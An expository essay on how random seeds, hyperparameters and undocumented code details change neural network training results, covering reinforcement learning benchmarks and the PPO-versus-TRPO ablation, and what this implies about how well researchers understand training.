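# Random-seed and hyperparameter sensitivity as evidence about how well people understand neural network training

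## Seeds, hyperparameters and what it means to understand training

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines an input, such as an image or a passage of text, with a large set of numbers called weights to produce an output, such as a label or the next word. Training means adjusting the weights until the network does some task well. A computer program makes these adjustments using examples, and people decide how it does so.

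Two training runs of the same network on the same examples can end with different scores when only the program's random numbers differ. Doubling one setting, or changing one undocumented line of code, can change the score even more. Since 2017 researchers have documented such differences in several branches of machine learning, and some people take them as evidence that the field can train networks without knowing much about why its methods work. Whether they are right depends partly on what happens during training and partly on what counts as understanding it.

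### How training works

Training starts from weights that the program draws at random. The program then takes a batch, a small group of examples from the training data, and computes the network's outputs for them. A loss function turns those outputs into a single number that measures how wrong they are. Calculus supplies the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The program moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

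w_new = w_old − η · g

Here w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Training repeats this update with each new batch. One pass through all the training data is an epoch, and training may last many epochs. People usually score the finished model on a test set of examples kept out of training.

The learning rate is the classic example of a setting that matters. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss is ½cw², which is lowest at w = 0 and curves more steeply when c is larger. The gradient is cw, so each step with learning rate η multiplies the weight by (1 − ηc). If c is 1, a learning rate of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the distance to the minimum after each step. Doubling the rate to 1.6 makes the weight overshoot to the other side, at 60% of its former distance, so training still succeeds but more slowly. Doubling from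 1.2 to 2.4 instead makes each step end 1.4 times as far from the minimum as it began, and the loss grows without limit. Training diverges when η exceeds 2/c. Real networks have many weights, and the steepness of the loss differs between directions and changes during training, so engineers mostly find a good rate by trying several.

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training rather than learned from the data. They include the learning rate, the schedule for lowering it, the batch size and the number of epochs. The recipe is everything that specifies the training procedure apart from the random draws: the data, architecture (the layout of the network), optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), hyperparameters and code. A run is one complete execution of a recipe, from starting weights to final model.

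### Where randomness enters

The starting weights and the order of the training examples are drawn at random, and many recipes include other random draws. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists data augmentation, which alters training examples at random (flipping an image, for example), dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, and the random split of the data into training and test sets. A number called the random seed fixes the draws, so two runs with the same seed should in principle agree exactly. In practice they may differ slightly, because processors working in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Run-to-run variance is the spread of results when the same recipe is run repeatedly and only the seed, or only this hardware effect, varies.

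Measurements make it look doubtful that the spread between runs can be divided among its sources, such as starting weights and data order. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes an experiment on image networks that varied one of three sources (starting weights, data order, augmentation) while keeping the other two fixed. In 4-epoch runs, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.45 when all three varied. In 64-epoch runs, varying any one source produced as much variance as varying all three.

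Language models show something similar. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a model with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), five times in each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a third of its value, so the ranking of these three figures means little. It is safer to conclude that either source alone produces most of the spread.

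In image generation the sources of randomness do differ in size, but their separate variances still do not sum to the total. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports on SiT, an image generator whose training also adds fresh random noise at every step. It uses FID, a score that compares generated images with real ones. The standard deviation of FID across seeds was 0.438 when everything varied, 0.336 when only the noise varied, 0.294 when only the starting weights varied and 0.221 when only the data order varied. If the contributions were independent and additive, the variances (the squares of these figures) for the three sources would sum to the total variance, but they sum to about 29% more. The paper also reports 24 retraining runs with every draw held fixed, which left only the rounding effects of parallel hardware, and concludes that the intended random draws drive the spread.

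### Three kinds of sensitivity

Seed sensitivity is the clearest case. There is no reason to prefer one seed to another, so differences between seeds are noise when comparing two methods. If one method beats another by less than the usual difference between seeds, a single run of each provides almost no evidence about which is better.

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose, and some values are better than others. Comparisons between methods are unfair when one has been tuned more, since a method tried with two hundred settings has an advantage over one tried with three. The number of settings tried to get the published result is the method's tuning budget, and papers do not always report it.

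Sensitivity to implementation details is harder to notice. An implementation detail is a choice in the code that changes the training procedure but that the paper omits or mentions only in passing. Shrinking unusually large gradients before taking a step could be one. Whether a setting counts as a hyperparameter or an implementation detail depends partly on disclosure, since one paper may list it in an appendix while another includes it only in the code. The difference matters a lot to readers trying to reproduce a result, because they won't think to vary a choice they don't know exists.

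Seed and hyperparameter effects also overlap. Searching for good hyperparameters often involves random draws, and the review *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) cites work in which three search methods (random search, grid search and Bayesian optimization) produced significant variation compared with other sources. Different starting weights may also lead a search to settle on different hyperparameters. Repeating the whole search many times would address this, but *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that doing so often takes too much computation. Researchers then search once, fix the hyperparameters and vary the other sources of randomness, which makes their conclusions somewhat less reliable.

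### Understanding as the ability to answer "what if"

Sensitivity to seeds and hyperparameters is a fact about training, so using it to judge how well people understand training requires some account of understanding. The philosopher James Woodward gives a suitable one in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his theory, X causes Y if Y would change under some intervention on X, meaning a change to X that affects Y only through X. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a pianist who would have made a louder sound if he had struck the key harder. Woodward holds that a good explanation lets people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For example, explaining a patient's recovery by a drug amounts to claiming that the patient would probably not have recovered without it.

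The reviewer objects that Woodward's theory seems circular as a definition of "cause", because "intervention" is itself a causal notion, but grants that his defence works if the theory is about how to test causal claims. Testing is all that matters for neural networks, and the theory suits them unusually well because an engineer can change one line of a training recipe, hold the rest fixed and run it again. That is a cleaner intervention than is possible in most medical trials. The exception is a run so expensive that nobody will repeat it.

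Petri Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, argues that understanding is an ability and "consists of knowledge about relations of dependence". People show it by controlling a thing, anticipating what it will do, or explaining it to others. It comes in degrees, and someone can understand one aspect of a thing well and another hardly at all. He adds that good hunches are not enough in science, where people must be able to state the principles behind their predictions. On this account, an engineer with a reliable feel for learning rates has real understanding, though it is tacit.

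Counterfactual knowledge, knowing how the result would have differed if some part of the recipe had been different, is what this account picks out in the case of training. To see what it consists of, it helps to borrow an equation about plants. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, suppose that a plant's height Y depends on water X₁ and fertilizer X₂:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

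where U stands for unknown sources of error. The equation is no law of nature, and U is there to admit as much. They still count it as explanatory, because it correctly gives the change in height that would follow from a change in water or fertilizer. Now let Y be the final score of a training run, let the X's be parts of the recipe, and let U be whatever the seed contributes. (The neat addition is a simplification, as will appear.) Four questions follow.

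The *spread* question is how much a rerun would differ, that is, how large U is. The *effect* question is what a given change would do to the result. The *attribution* question is which part of a recipe produces its gain over the baseline, the existing method people compare it with. The *transfer* question is whether the answer still holds for a larger network or a different task.

Hitchcock and Woodward judge an explanation's depth by how well it transfers, and call it shallow when it holds only over a narrow range of changes. The plant equation is shallow because it fails if the plant gets the whole season's water in the last week, even though the total is the same. A theory of plant physiology would still hold under such changes. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls a causal claim "sensitive" when it would stop holding in somewhat different circumstances. Throwing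 a rock at a bottle breaks it in nearly any circumstances, but scratching one's nose breaks a bottle only if, say, a friend has promised to throw a rock at that signal. A training result, by contrast, is called sensitive when the score itself changes a lot. If a learning rate had the same huge effect on the score of every network anyone tried, the training result would be sensitive even though the causal claim held across all those networks.

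### An engineer and a doubled learning rate

In an invented example, an engineer trains an image classifier with a learning rate of 0.1 and gets 93.0% accuracy. A colleague asks what would have happened at 0.2.

Suppose she has run the recipe with five seeds and got scores from 92.6% to 93.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. She can say roughly how much the score varies between seeds. She also knows that a single run at 0.2 scoring 92.8% would not show whether that setting affects the score, because 92.8% is within the range she has already seen.

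She then says that accuracy would fall by about a point on average. Five runs at 0.2 average 91.9%, so she was right about the effect. Being right matters because Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, measure how much someone understands by the number and precision of their *correct* what-if inferences. She would have understood more if she had also known that 0.11 would change almost nothing and that 0.8 would make the loss diverge.

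Next she adds warm-up, in which the steps start tiny and lengthen over the first few epochs, and doubles the learning rate. The new recipe averages 93.9%. To find out which change is responsible, she runs an ablation, an experiment that removes one part to see what it contributes. Warm-up with the old rate gives 93.1%, and the doubled rate without warm-up gives 91.9%, as before. Neither change alone comes close to producing the gain. Warm-up makes the higher rate usable, and the higher rate then improves the score, so the gain is not the sum of two separate contributions. If she had published only the final score and credited it to a better learning rate, readers who doubled their own rate without warm-up would have lost a point.

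Finally, the colleague asks her about a network ten times the size. She can't answer if she knows only that a learning rate of 0.2 with warm-up worked here, but she may have a good answer if she knows what sets the highest usable rate. For a quadratic loss with one weight and curvature c, for example, the limit is known to be 2/c.

### The argument under test

The inference from sensitivity to shallow understanding goes like this:

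1. The results of training swing widely with some factor: the seed, a hyperparameter or an implementation detail.
2. The people who train networks did not foresee the swing.
3. So their counterfactual knowledge of training was shallow.

A version of this reasoning lies behind the complaint, much disputed among researchers, that deep learning resembles alchemy.

Most published evidence bears on step 1, because swings are easy to measure, but the argument depends mainly on step 2. In the one-weight example, raising the learning rate from just below 2/c to just above it makes training diverge instead of converge. Anybody who has done the algebra expects this, so sensitivity alone doesn't show that people were surprised. People can also be wrong when results are insensitive, as when everyone believes a component is essential and an ablation shows that removing it changes nothing.

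Finding out what people expected is difficult, and asking them afterwards is a poor method. Ylikoski describes experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues, who asked participants to rate how well they understood various devices, explain in detail how the devices worked, and then rate themselves again. The ratings dropped sharply. This overconfidence mainly affected explanations, and people judged their knowledge of facts and procedures fairly well. Ylikoski hypothesizes that scientists are prone to the same illusion. If he is right, an engineer could correctly judge that she knows a recipe that works but overestimate how well she understands why it works.

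Predictions written down before the experiment are better evidence. What researchers do is also some evidence. A researcher who reports a half-point gain from one run per method is acting as if reruns would differ by less than that. But the same researcher may know that they differ by more, and have done no further runs because there was no money or no reviewer asked for them, so it can be hard to tell bad practice from ignorance.

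Step 3 needs a limit on what counts as a failure to predict. If training is chaotic, it may be impossible to predict how a run with a particular seed will turn out, even when the statistics over many seeds are well known. The fair test is therefore whether people predicted how much results vary across seeds and how a change would affect the average. The conclusion should also cover only what was tested, since someone who misjudged the effect of the seed may still have known a good deal about the learning rate.

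Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that scientific understanding belongs to a community and consists of its collective ability to reason about and manipulate what it studies. By that standard, if one group had measured and reported a change in results across seeds or hyperparameters, the field already partly understood it, even if most researchers kept publishing single runs. How widely the people choosing training recipes knew about it has to be established case by case.

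## Deep reinforcement learning benchmarks and the number of seeds

In reinforcement learning a program learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. The program, or agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, then acts again in the new situation. The policy is the rule that turns situations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights so that the agent collects more reward. Researchers usually score a run by its return, the total reward in one episode (one attempt at the task), averaged over many episodes.

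Results can be expected to vary more between runs in deep reinforcement learning than in image classification, because an agent's actions determine which situations it meets, while a classifier sees the same photographs regardless of its mistakes. An agent that does badly early may therefore spend much of its training dealing with the consequences. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) compared reinforcement learning with learning from labelled data by training each system 100 times. With labelled data, the gap between the 5th-percentile and 95th-percentile runs was at most 5% of the score range. On one reinforcement learning task, swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of the runs of the popular algorithm PPO failed.

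Much of the research uses simulated robots. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional robot with two legs that earns reward for running forward. Hopper has one leg, and its episodes end early if it falls. It also earns a bonus for each step before it falls, so an agent that only stays upright for a full 1,000-step episode scores about 1,000, while a good one scores around 3,000.

### Four algorithms and three versions of one of them

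Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested the common baseline algorithms TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy, and PPO is a simpler method with the same aim. The researchers started from default settings and changed one thing at a time. They trained five runs per setting, using the same five seeds throughout, and scored the agents after 2 million simulator steps.

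The most dramatic result came from changing the size of PPO's policy network. With two hidden layers of 64 units each, PPO averaged 2790 on Hopper. With layers of 400 and 300 units it averaged 61, which means the robot fell over almost at once. On HalfCheetah the same change lowered the score from 2201 to −1180. Variation between seeds cannot explain drops this large, because the standard errors on Hopper were 62 and 33.

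Larger networks did not always lower scores. The same enlargement raised TRPO's Hopper score from 2674 to 2980 in its original code, and enlarging PPO's value network, a second network that estimates future reward, made almost no difference on Hopper (2704 against 2790). Henderson and colleagues found that each update changed PPO's policy about 34 times as much with the large policy network as with the small one, by a standard measure of the distance between two policies. They suggest that a larger network may need a lower learning rate or a tighter limit on updates. This helps explain the collapse in hindsight, and it resembles the one-weight example in the previous section, where too long a step made training diverge. Someone who reported only the result with the large policy network would have concluded that PPO cannot learn Hopper.

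The researchers also ran three public versions of TRPO with matching hyperparameters. The table gives the average return and standard error over five runs.

| TRPO code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1939 ± 140 | 2674 ± 227 |
| rllab library | 834 ± 317 | 1303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines library | 205 ± 256 | 2828 ± 70 |

The Baselines version was the worst of the three on HalfCheetah and the best on Hopper, so the better implementation depends on the task. A new method that scored 1,500 on HalfCheetah would beat TRPO by a wide margin in two libraries and lose to it in the third. The settings were not quite identical. Henderson and colleagues note that the rllab version estimated future reward with a linear function instead of a neural network. But a paper reporting "we compared against TRPO" would leave out that sort of difference. Four earlier papers that ran TRPO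 on HalfCheetah reported average returns of roughly 1,900, 3,000, 3,900 and 4,000, though they did not all train for the same length of time.

### What the split-half test proves

Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They divided the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves, which plot the score against training time, were clearly different. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation inside each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if there is no real difference.

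All ten runs in this experiment came from one recipe, so there was no real difference between the two groups. The paper's statement that changing the seeds can create "statistically different distributions" is therefore wrong if taken literally. The experiment proves that two five-run averages of one method can look like two methods. If a researcher had presented one of the groups as a new method, the figure would have been publishable.

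The experiment does not prove that this happens often. With a valid test, a p-value this low should turn up about once in 600 tries when there is no real difference, so either the researchers were unlucky or the test overstated the evidence. The published numbers give reason for caution about the test, because a t of 9.09 between two groups of five corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00002, not 0.0016. The paper describes the result as an average over the whole of training, which may explain the mismatch and also means that neither p-value is a usable error rate.

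Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured the false-alarm rate using 42 runs of DDPG with a single configuration. They repeatedly drew two groups of runs at random and tested for a difference at the 5% level. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, raised a false alarm slightly more than 5% of the time. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the runs, did so about 10% of the time. Five seeds and a suitable test therefore keep false alarms fairly rare, but the test is much worse at detecting real improvements.

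### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation across seeds, sd, and their true averages differ by d. With n runs of each, the measured gap between the averages has a standard error of sd × √(2/n). To pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, the measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line. Setting d equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

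n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (sd/d)² ≈ 15.7 (sd/d)²

If the standard deviation is 20% of the mean and the new method is truly 10% better, the standard deviation is twice the difference between the methods, and each method needs about 63 runs. Halving the gain to 5% quadruples the number to about 250.

Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah and found standard deviations over five runs of 38% of the mean for one variant and 20% for the other, so assuming a standard deviation of 20% is not pessimistic.

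The formula treats the standard deviation as known, so it overstates how often small samples detect a gain. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, avoided this by simulating thousands of comparisons and counting how often a t-test detected the gain. The table gives their results for normally distributed scores, with the gains converted using a standard deviation of 20%.

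| Runs per method | 10% gain | 20% gain | 40% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| 5 | 11% | 28% | 79% |
| 10 | 18% | 56% | 99% |

A comparison with 50 runs per method detects the 10% gain 69% of the time, and one with 100 runs detects it 94% of the time. This fits the formula, which gives 63 runs for an 80% detection rate.

Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs behind the results in seven earlier papers. Most used five or fewer, and one used between three and nine. Two reported only their best runs, which raises the score even if the method is no better. With five runs per method, a true gain of 10% is statistically significant only about one time in nine, because the measured gain has to be around 29% or more to be distinguished from noise. So if journals and conferences favor significant results, real gains of about 10% will be published at about three times their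 true size.

A test with few runs can miss larger gains too. In the DDPG comparison, the second variant scored 39% higher than the first over five runs each, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). Colas and colleagues calculated that a test with five runs of each variant had a 51% chance of missing a gain of that size, compared with 19% for ten. They then ran each variant ten times, and the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

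This calculation requires the standard deviation, which a handful of runs estimates badly. In one worked example in *How Many Random Seeds?*, the correct answer is 17 runs per method, but a researcher whose five-run pilot study put the standard deviation at 0.6 instead of the true 1.0 would choose 7. The paper recommends running at least 20 seeds in the pilot and then using more than the formula gives. A field that habitually ran three to five seeds could not have determined from its own experiments how much results vary between seeds.

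### A hundred runs on Atari

The problem also appeared outside the robot tasks, which might have been unusually noisy. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. Most published results on it came from three or five runs, and papers usually summarized them by the median score across the games. They trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each, then drew small groups of these runs to see what a paper with few seeds might have reported.

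The published medians were well above or well below what the algorithms achieve on average. One algorithm, DER, may even be better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. Agarwal and colleagues found that medians on this benchmark need closer to 50–100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 that practitioners used as a rule of thumb.

Even with reruns, a median taken over a few noisy runs is biased, meaning that on average it is off in a consistent direction. For the algorithm SPR, the median expected from five runs differed from the one expected from 100 by 0.03 points, while SPR's average advantage over a competitor was only 0.08. Some papers had also reported the best score reached during training instead of the score at the end. This changed results by more than the differences between the algorithms and explains why the algorithm CURL had seemed better than DER.

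Because most groups can do only three to ten runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range of plausible values instead of a single number. To compute the range, researchers resample the runs for each game separately, at random and with replacement, and recompute the overall score. They repeat this thousands of times and keep the middle 95% of the results. For the overall score, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of all scores and averages the rest. It varies much less between sets of runs than the median does.

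The 2019 guide by Colas and colleagues warns against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs, but it compares two algorithms on a single task, whereas ten runs on each of 26 games supply 260 scores to resample. With three runs per game, the intervals are still too narrow. An interval for the average across 26 games also gives little information about any one game.

The researchers also applied the method to other benchmarks and found that most algorithms on a popular set of control tasks did not consistently rank above the ones they were said to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of holding on a randomly chosen game.

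Researchers run few seeds partly because of the computing time required. Five runs on each of the 50-odd games in the full Atari benchmark take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor. Sixty-three runs per game would take more than 12,000 days.

### Measuring sensitivity to hyperparameters

Seeds are the easier half of the problem, since anyone with enough compute can measure their effect. Hyperparameters are harder because each one added multiplies the number of possible combinations. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 16 hyperparameters in DQN, an Atari algorithm from 2013, and 34 in Agent57, from 2020. Trying five values of each of DQN's 16 in every combination would mean testing over 150 billion settings.

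The usual tool is a sensitivity curve, which plots the score against one hyperparameter. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains how to read one: a curve that stays flat over a wide range means that the algorithm will be easy to set up, and a sharp change within a narrow range means trouble. Such curves work poorly with many hyperparameters or many tasks, and Adkins and colleagues proposed a single number to cover both. They rescale the scores so that tasks are comparable and define

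sensitivity = (average score with the best setting for each task) − (average score with the best single setting for all tasks)

Suppose hyperparameter setting A scores 1.0 on one task and 0.4 on another, while setting B scores 0.6 and 0.9. Tuning for each task separately gives an average of 0.95. The best single setting is B, which averages 0.75. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.20, which is the part of the score that depends on tuning for each task. A second measure counts how many hyperparameters need retuning to reach 95% of the fully tuned score.

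The researchers applied this to PPO and six variants, each of which rescales some quantity inside the algorithm. They tried five values for each of four hyperparameters, which makes 625 settings, and ran each algorithm 200 times per setting on each of five simulated robots, more than 4.3 million runs in total. Many people had thought such rescaling made algorithms easier to tune, and the inventors of some of these variants had presented them that way.

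None of the six variants both raised the score and lowered the sensitivity. The three that rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice, raised the tuned score but made PPO more dependent on tuning. For two of the three, sensitivity rose by more than the score did. Rescaling the agent's observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure.

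The five robots are fairly similar, and Adkins and colleagues acknowledge that at least one variant might do better on tasks whose rewards differ more in size. They also left out settings that made an algorithm diverge in more than 10% of runs, so the measure covers only settings where training mostly works. Within those limits, this is good evidence about the effect question because it tests a belief people already held, and the results contradicted that belief.

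The study also shows that limited computing power is no longer a general excuse for using few seeds. It used about 4.5 years of computing on one graphics processor. Each run took roughly half a minute because the simulator and the training both ran on the processor. Groups that work on simple robots can now run hundreds of seeds, though this is usually still out of reach for groups that work on large games or large models.

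### Whether practice has improved

Reporting has changed since 2017. Tanaka and Mahmood describe the confidence interval for the interquartile mean as one of the most popular measures of uncertainty in the field, but they object that it doesn't measure how much individual runs vary. The width of a confidence interval for a mean shrinks toward zero with more runs, while the differences between runs remain, so a paper can report a narrow interval for an algorithm that fails in three runs out of ten.

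The standard deviation can mislead as well. Tanaka and Mahmood ran PPO and another algorithm, SAC, 100 times on each of 59 robot tasks, and only about 32% of the sets of scores were consistent with a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Others were lopsided or had two peaks, one for runs that learned the task and one for runs that did not. On the pendulum task, the range within one standard deviation of the mean did not include any of the failed runs. They recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Using this measure, they found that normalizing the signals inside the network narrowed the spread for PPO but left it mostly unchanged for SAC, so researchers now know something about what controls the spread as well as how large it is.

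*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) points out that the earlier statistical work took each run's score as given. When test maps are randomly generated, the score also depends on which maps the agent gets and on chance during the test, so running more seeds does not make up for testing on too few maps.

The number of seeds researchers use seems to have changed less than their statistical methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the sample-size formula to reinforcement learning late in language model training. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. The paper notes that many published gains are about 2 points and that "almost nobody runs a hundred seeds". This is a practitioner's impression, not a count of papers, but the cost of such runs makes it plausible.

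### What researchers knew

Researchers in 2017 knew that runs differ. They averaged over seeds, and those who reported only their best runs must have seen the worse ones. But they did not know how much runs differ, and could not have learned this from three or five. The strongest evidence is the rule of thumb about 20 or 30 runs, a stated belief about the size of the spread that measurements later contradicted, at least for Atari medians. Anyone can now look up the spread for the standard benchmarks, so by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's community standard the field knows it, although many of its papers do not act on it.

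Researchers knew less about the effects of their design choices, and running more seeds would not have revealed them. A thousand runs of PPO with the small network would have given a precise average but no sign that the large network would fail. People believed that rescaling makes algorithms easier to tune until somebody ran the millions of experiments needed to check it. Henderson and colleagues measured how far each update moved the policy, which made it possible to explain the collapse of PPO. The gap between the three versions of TRPO remained unexplained because they did not isolate the lines of code responsible.

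## PPO against TRPO: which part of the algorithm did the work

Comparing TRPO with its successor, PPO, raises the same problem as the unexplained gap between the three versions of TRPO. The two algorithms have different published formulas, but the programs that people ran also differed in many smaller ways. For about three years, researchers mostly credited PPO's higher scores to its formula. An experiment in 2020 then traced most of the gain to the other differences in the code.

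### How the two algorithms work

Both are policy gradient methods. The agent acts for a while under its current policy, and the program records each situation s, each action a and an estimate A of the action's advantage. The policy gradient is the average, over these records, of

∇ log π(a|s) · A

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. A step in this direction makes an action more likely if it did better than the policy's usual choice and less likely if it did worse.

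After one step the records are out of date, because the old policy produced them. Simulating new ones takes time, so it is tempting to take several steps with the same records. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warn that this often changes the policy far too much. Both algorithms therefore use the probability ratio

r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the new one chooses it with probability 0.3, r is 1.5. The average of r·A estimates how much the new policy improves on the old one, and the program can compute it without new records. The estimate is reliable only while the new policy stays inside a "trust region" of policies similar to the old one.

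TRPO, short for trust region policy optimization, limits the change explicitly. It maximizes the average of r·A subject to

average KL(π_old, π_new) ≤ δ

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the sum, over all actions, of π_old · log(π_old/π_new), and it is zero when the policies agree. If the old policy chooses between two actions 50–50 and the new one chooses 60–40, the KL divergence is about 0.02.

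The limit has a theoretical basis. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) proves that if each update maximizes the estimated improvement minus a suitable penalty on the largest KL divergence in any situation, the expected return never falls. The working algorithm uses the average KL divergence instead of the largest. It also replaces the penalty with a limit because, as Schulman and colleagues explain, no single penalty strength works well across different problems. It solves the constrained problem approximately, which takes a lot of computation with second derivatives.

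PPO, or proximal policy optimization, replaces the limit with a change to the objective, so that ordinary gradient steps are enough. It maximizes the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

The clip function keeps r between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 1, raising r from 1 to 1.2 raises the objective from 1 to 1.2, but raising r further doesn't change it. With an advantage of −1, lowering r below 0.8 doesn't raise the objective. Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved r in the wrong direction. If a bad action (A = −1) has become more likely, with r = 1.5, the objective is −1.5 instead of −1.2, so the gradient still pushes the action's probability down.

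### The evidence for clipping in 2017

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip by training agents on seven simulated robots, with three seeds each, and rescaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because training went badly wrong on HalfCheetah. In a separate comparison, PPO beat earlier methods, including TRPO, on almost all the robots.

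Neither experiment establishes that clipping is the reason for PPO's success, though people drew that conclusion from the results, and *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes it as widely believed. The first experiment varied only the objective and its own settings, ε and the penalty strengths, so the version without clipping ran with other hyperparameters that might have suited it badly. The second experiment changed the whole program, so it could not separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the code around it.

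### Nine changes that the paper hardly mentioned

Engstrom and colleagues read the standard PPO code in the OpenAI Baselines library and found nine features that the PPO paper omits or barely describes and that the corresponding TRPO code lacked. They call these code-level optimizations.

Four of the nine implementation details in the PPO code rescale or limit the numbers the agent receives. The code divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, clips them to a fixed range, normalizes observations to mean 0 and variance 1, and clips those too. Two others concern the networks, which start from random orthogonal weights with a different scale for each layer and use tanh between layers. Two more limit the updates, by sometimes lowering the learning rate during training and by shrinking any gradient whose overall length exceeds 0.5. The last applies a clip like PPO's to the value network's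 training, so that its estimates do not move too far from the previous ones.

A full ablation of nine features, each on or off, has 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Engstrom and colleagues had enough compute for only four features: value clipping, reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate. They tested all 16 combinations on two robots, Walker2d and Humanoid. For each combination they tried a range of learning rates with five seeds and kept the learning rate with the best average. Every feature except value clipping changed the results a lot, and PPO needed all three of these to reach its highest score in the search.

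### Dividing the gain between formula and code

In the decisive experiment, the researchers ran both PPO and TRPO with and without the code-level optimizations. PPO-M is PPO without them, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them. They trained at least 80 agents for each average, far more than was usual at the time.

| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
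| PPO-M | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO+ | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |

PPO outscores TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Getting from TRPO to PPO means changing both the algorithm and the code, and the share of the lead attributed to each depends on which is changed first.

| Change in average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
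| TRPO to PPO, plain code | −56 | +99 | +88 |
| TRPO to PPO, optimized code | +242 | +47 | −224 |
| Plain to optimized code, in TRPO | +259 | +423 | +444 |
| Plain to optimized code, in PPO | +557 | +371 | +132 |

One reasonable way to divide the credit is to average the two routes. The code then accounts for 408 of the 501 points on Walker2d (81%) and 397 of the 470 on Hopper (84%). On Humanoid it accounts for 288 points, which is more than the whole gain, because switching algorithms lowers the score by 68 on average.

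Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the code matters more than the choice of algorithm, and on these three robots it clearly does. But their figures show that the algorithm also has an effect, although they write that it does not seem to have a significant one once the code is the same. With optimized code, TRPO beats PPO by 28% on Humanoid, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart (979 to 1083 for TRPO, 785 to 827 for PPO). On Walker2d, PPO wins, also by more than the confidence intervals can explain. The direction of the effect depends on the robot and on the code. The formula and the code interact, like the warm-up and the learning rate in the first section's invented example, so there is no unique way to divide the gain between them.

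The comparison was also somewhat uneven. PPO used the set of optimizations from the Baselines library, while TRPO+ used the best set found in a search, plus a KL limit that changes during training. Some of TRPO+'s lead on Humanoid may come from that extra tuning.

### Why the clip does not limit the first step

At the start of each update, the new policy is the old policy, so r is exactly 1 for every record. That is inside the clipping range, so clipping does not change the first gradient step. It can change later steps, but by then the policy may already have moved a long way.

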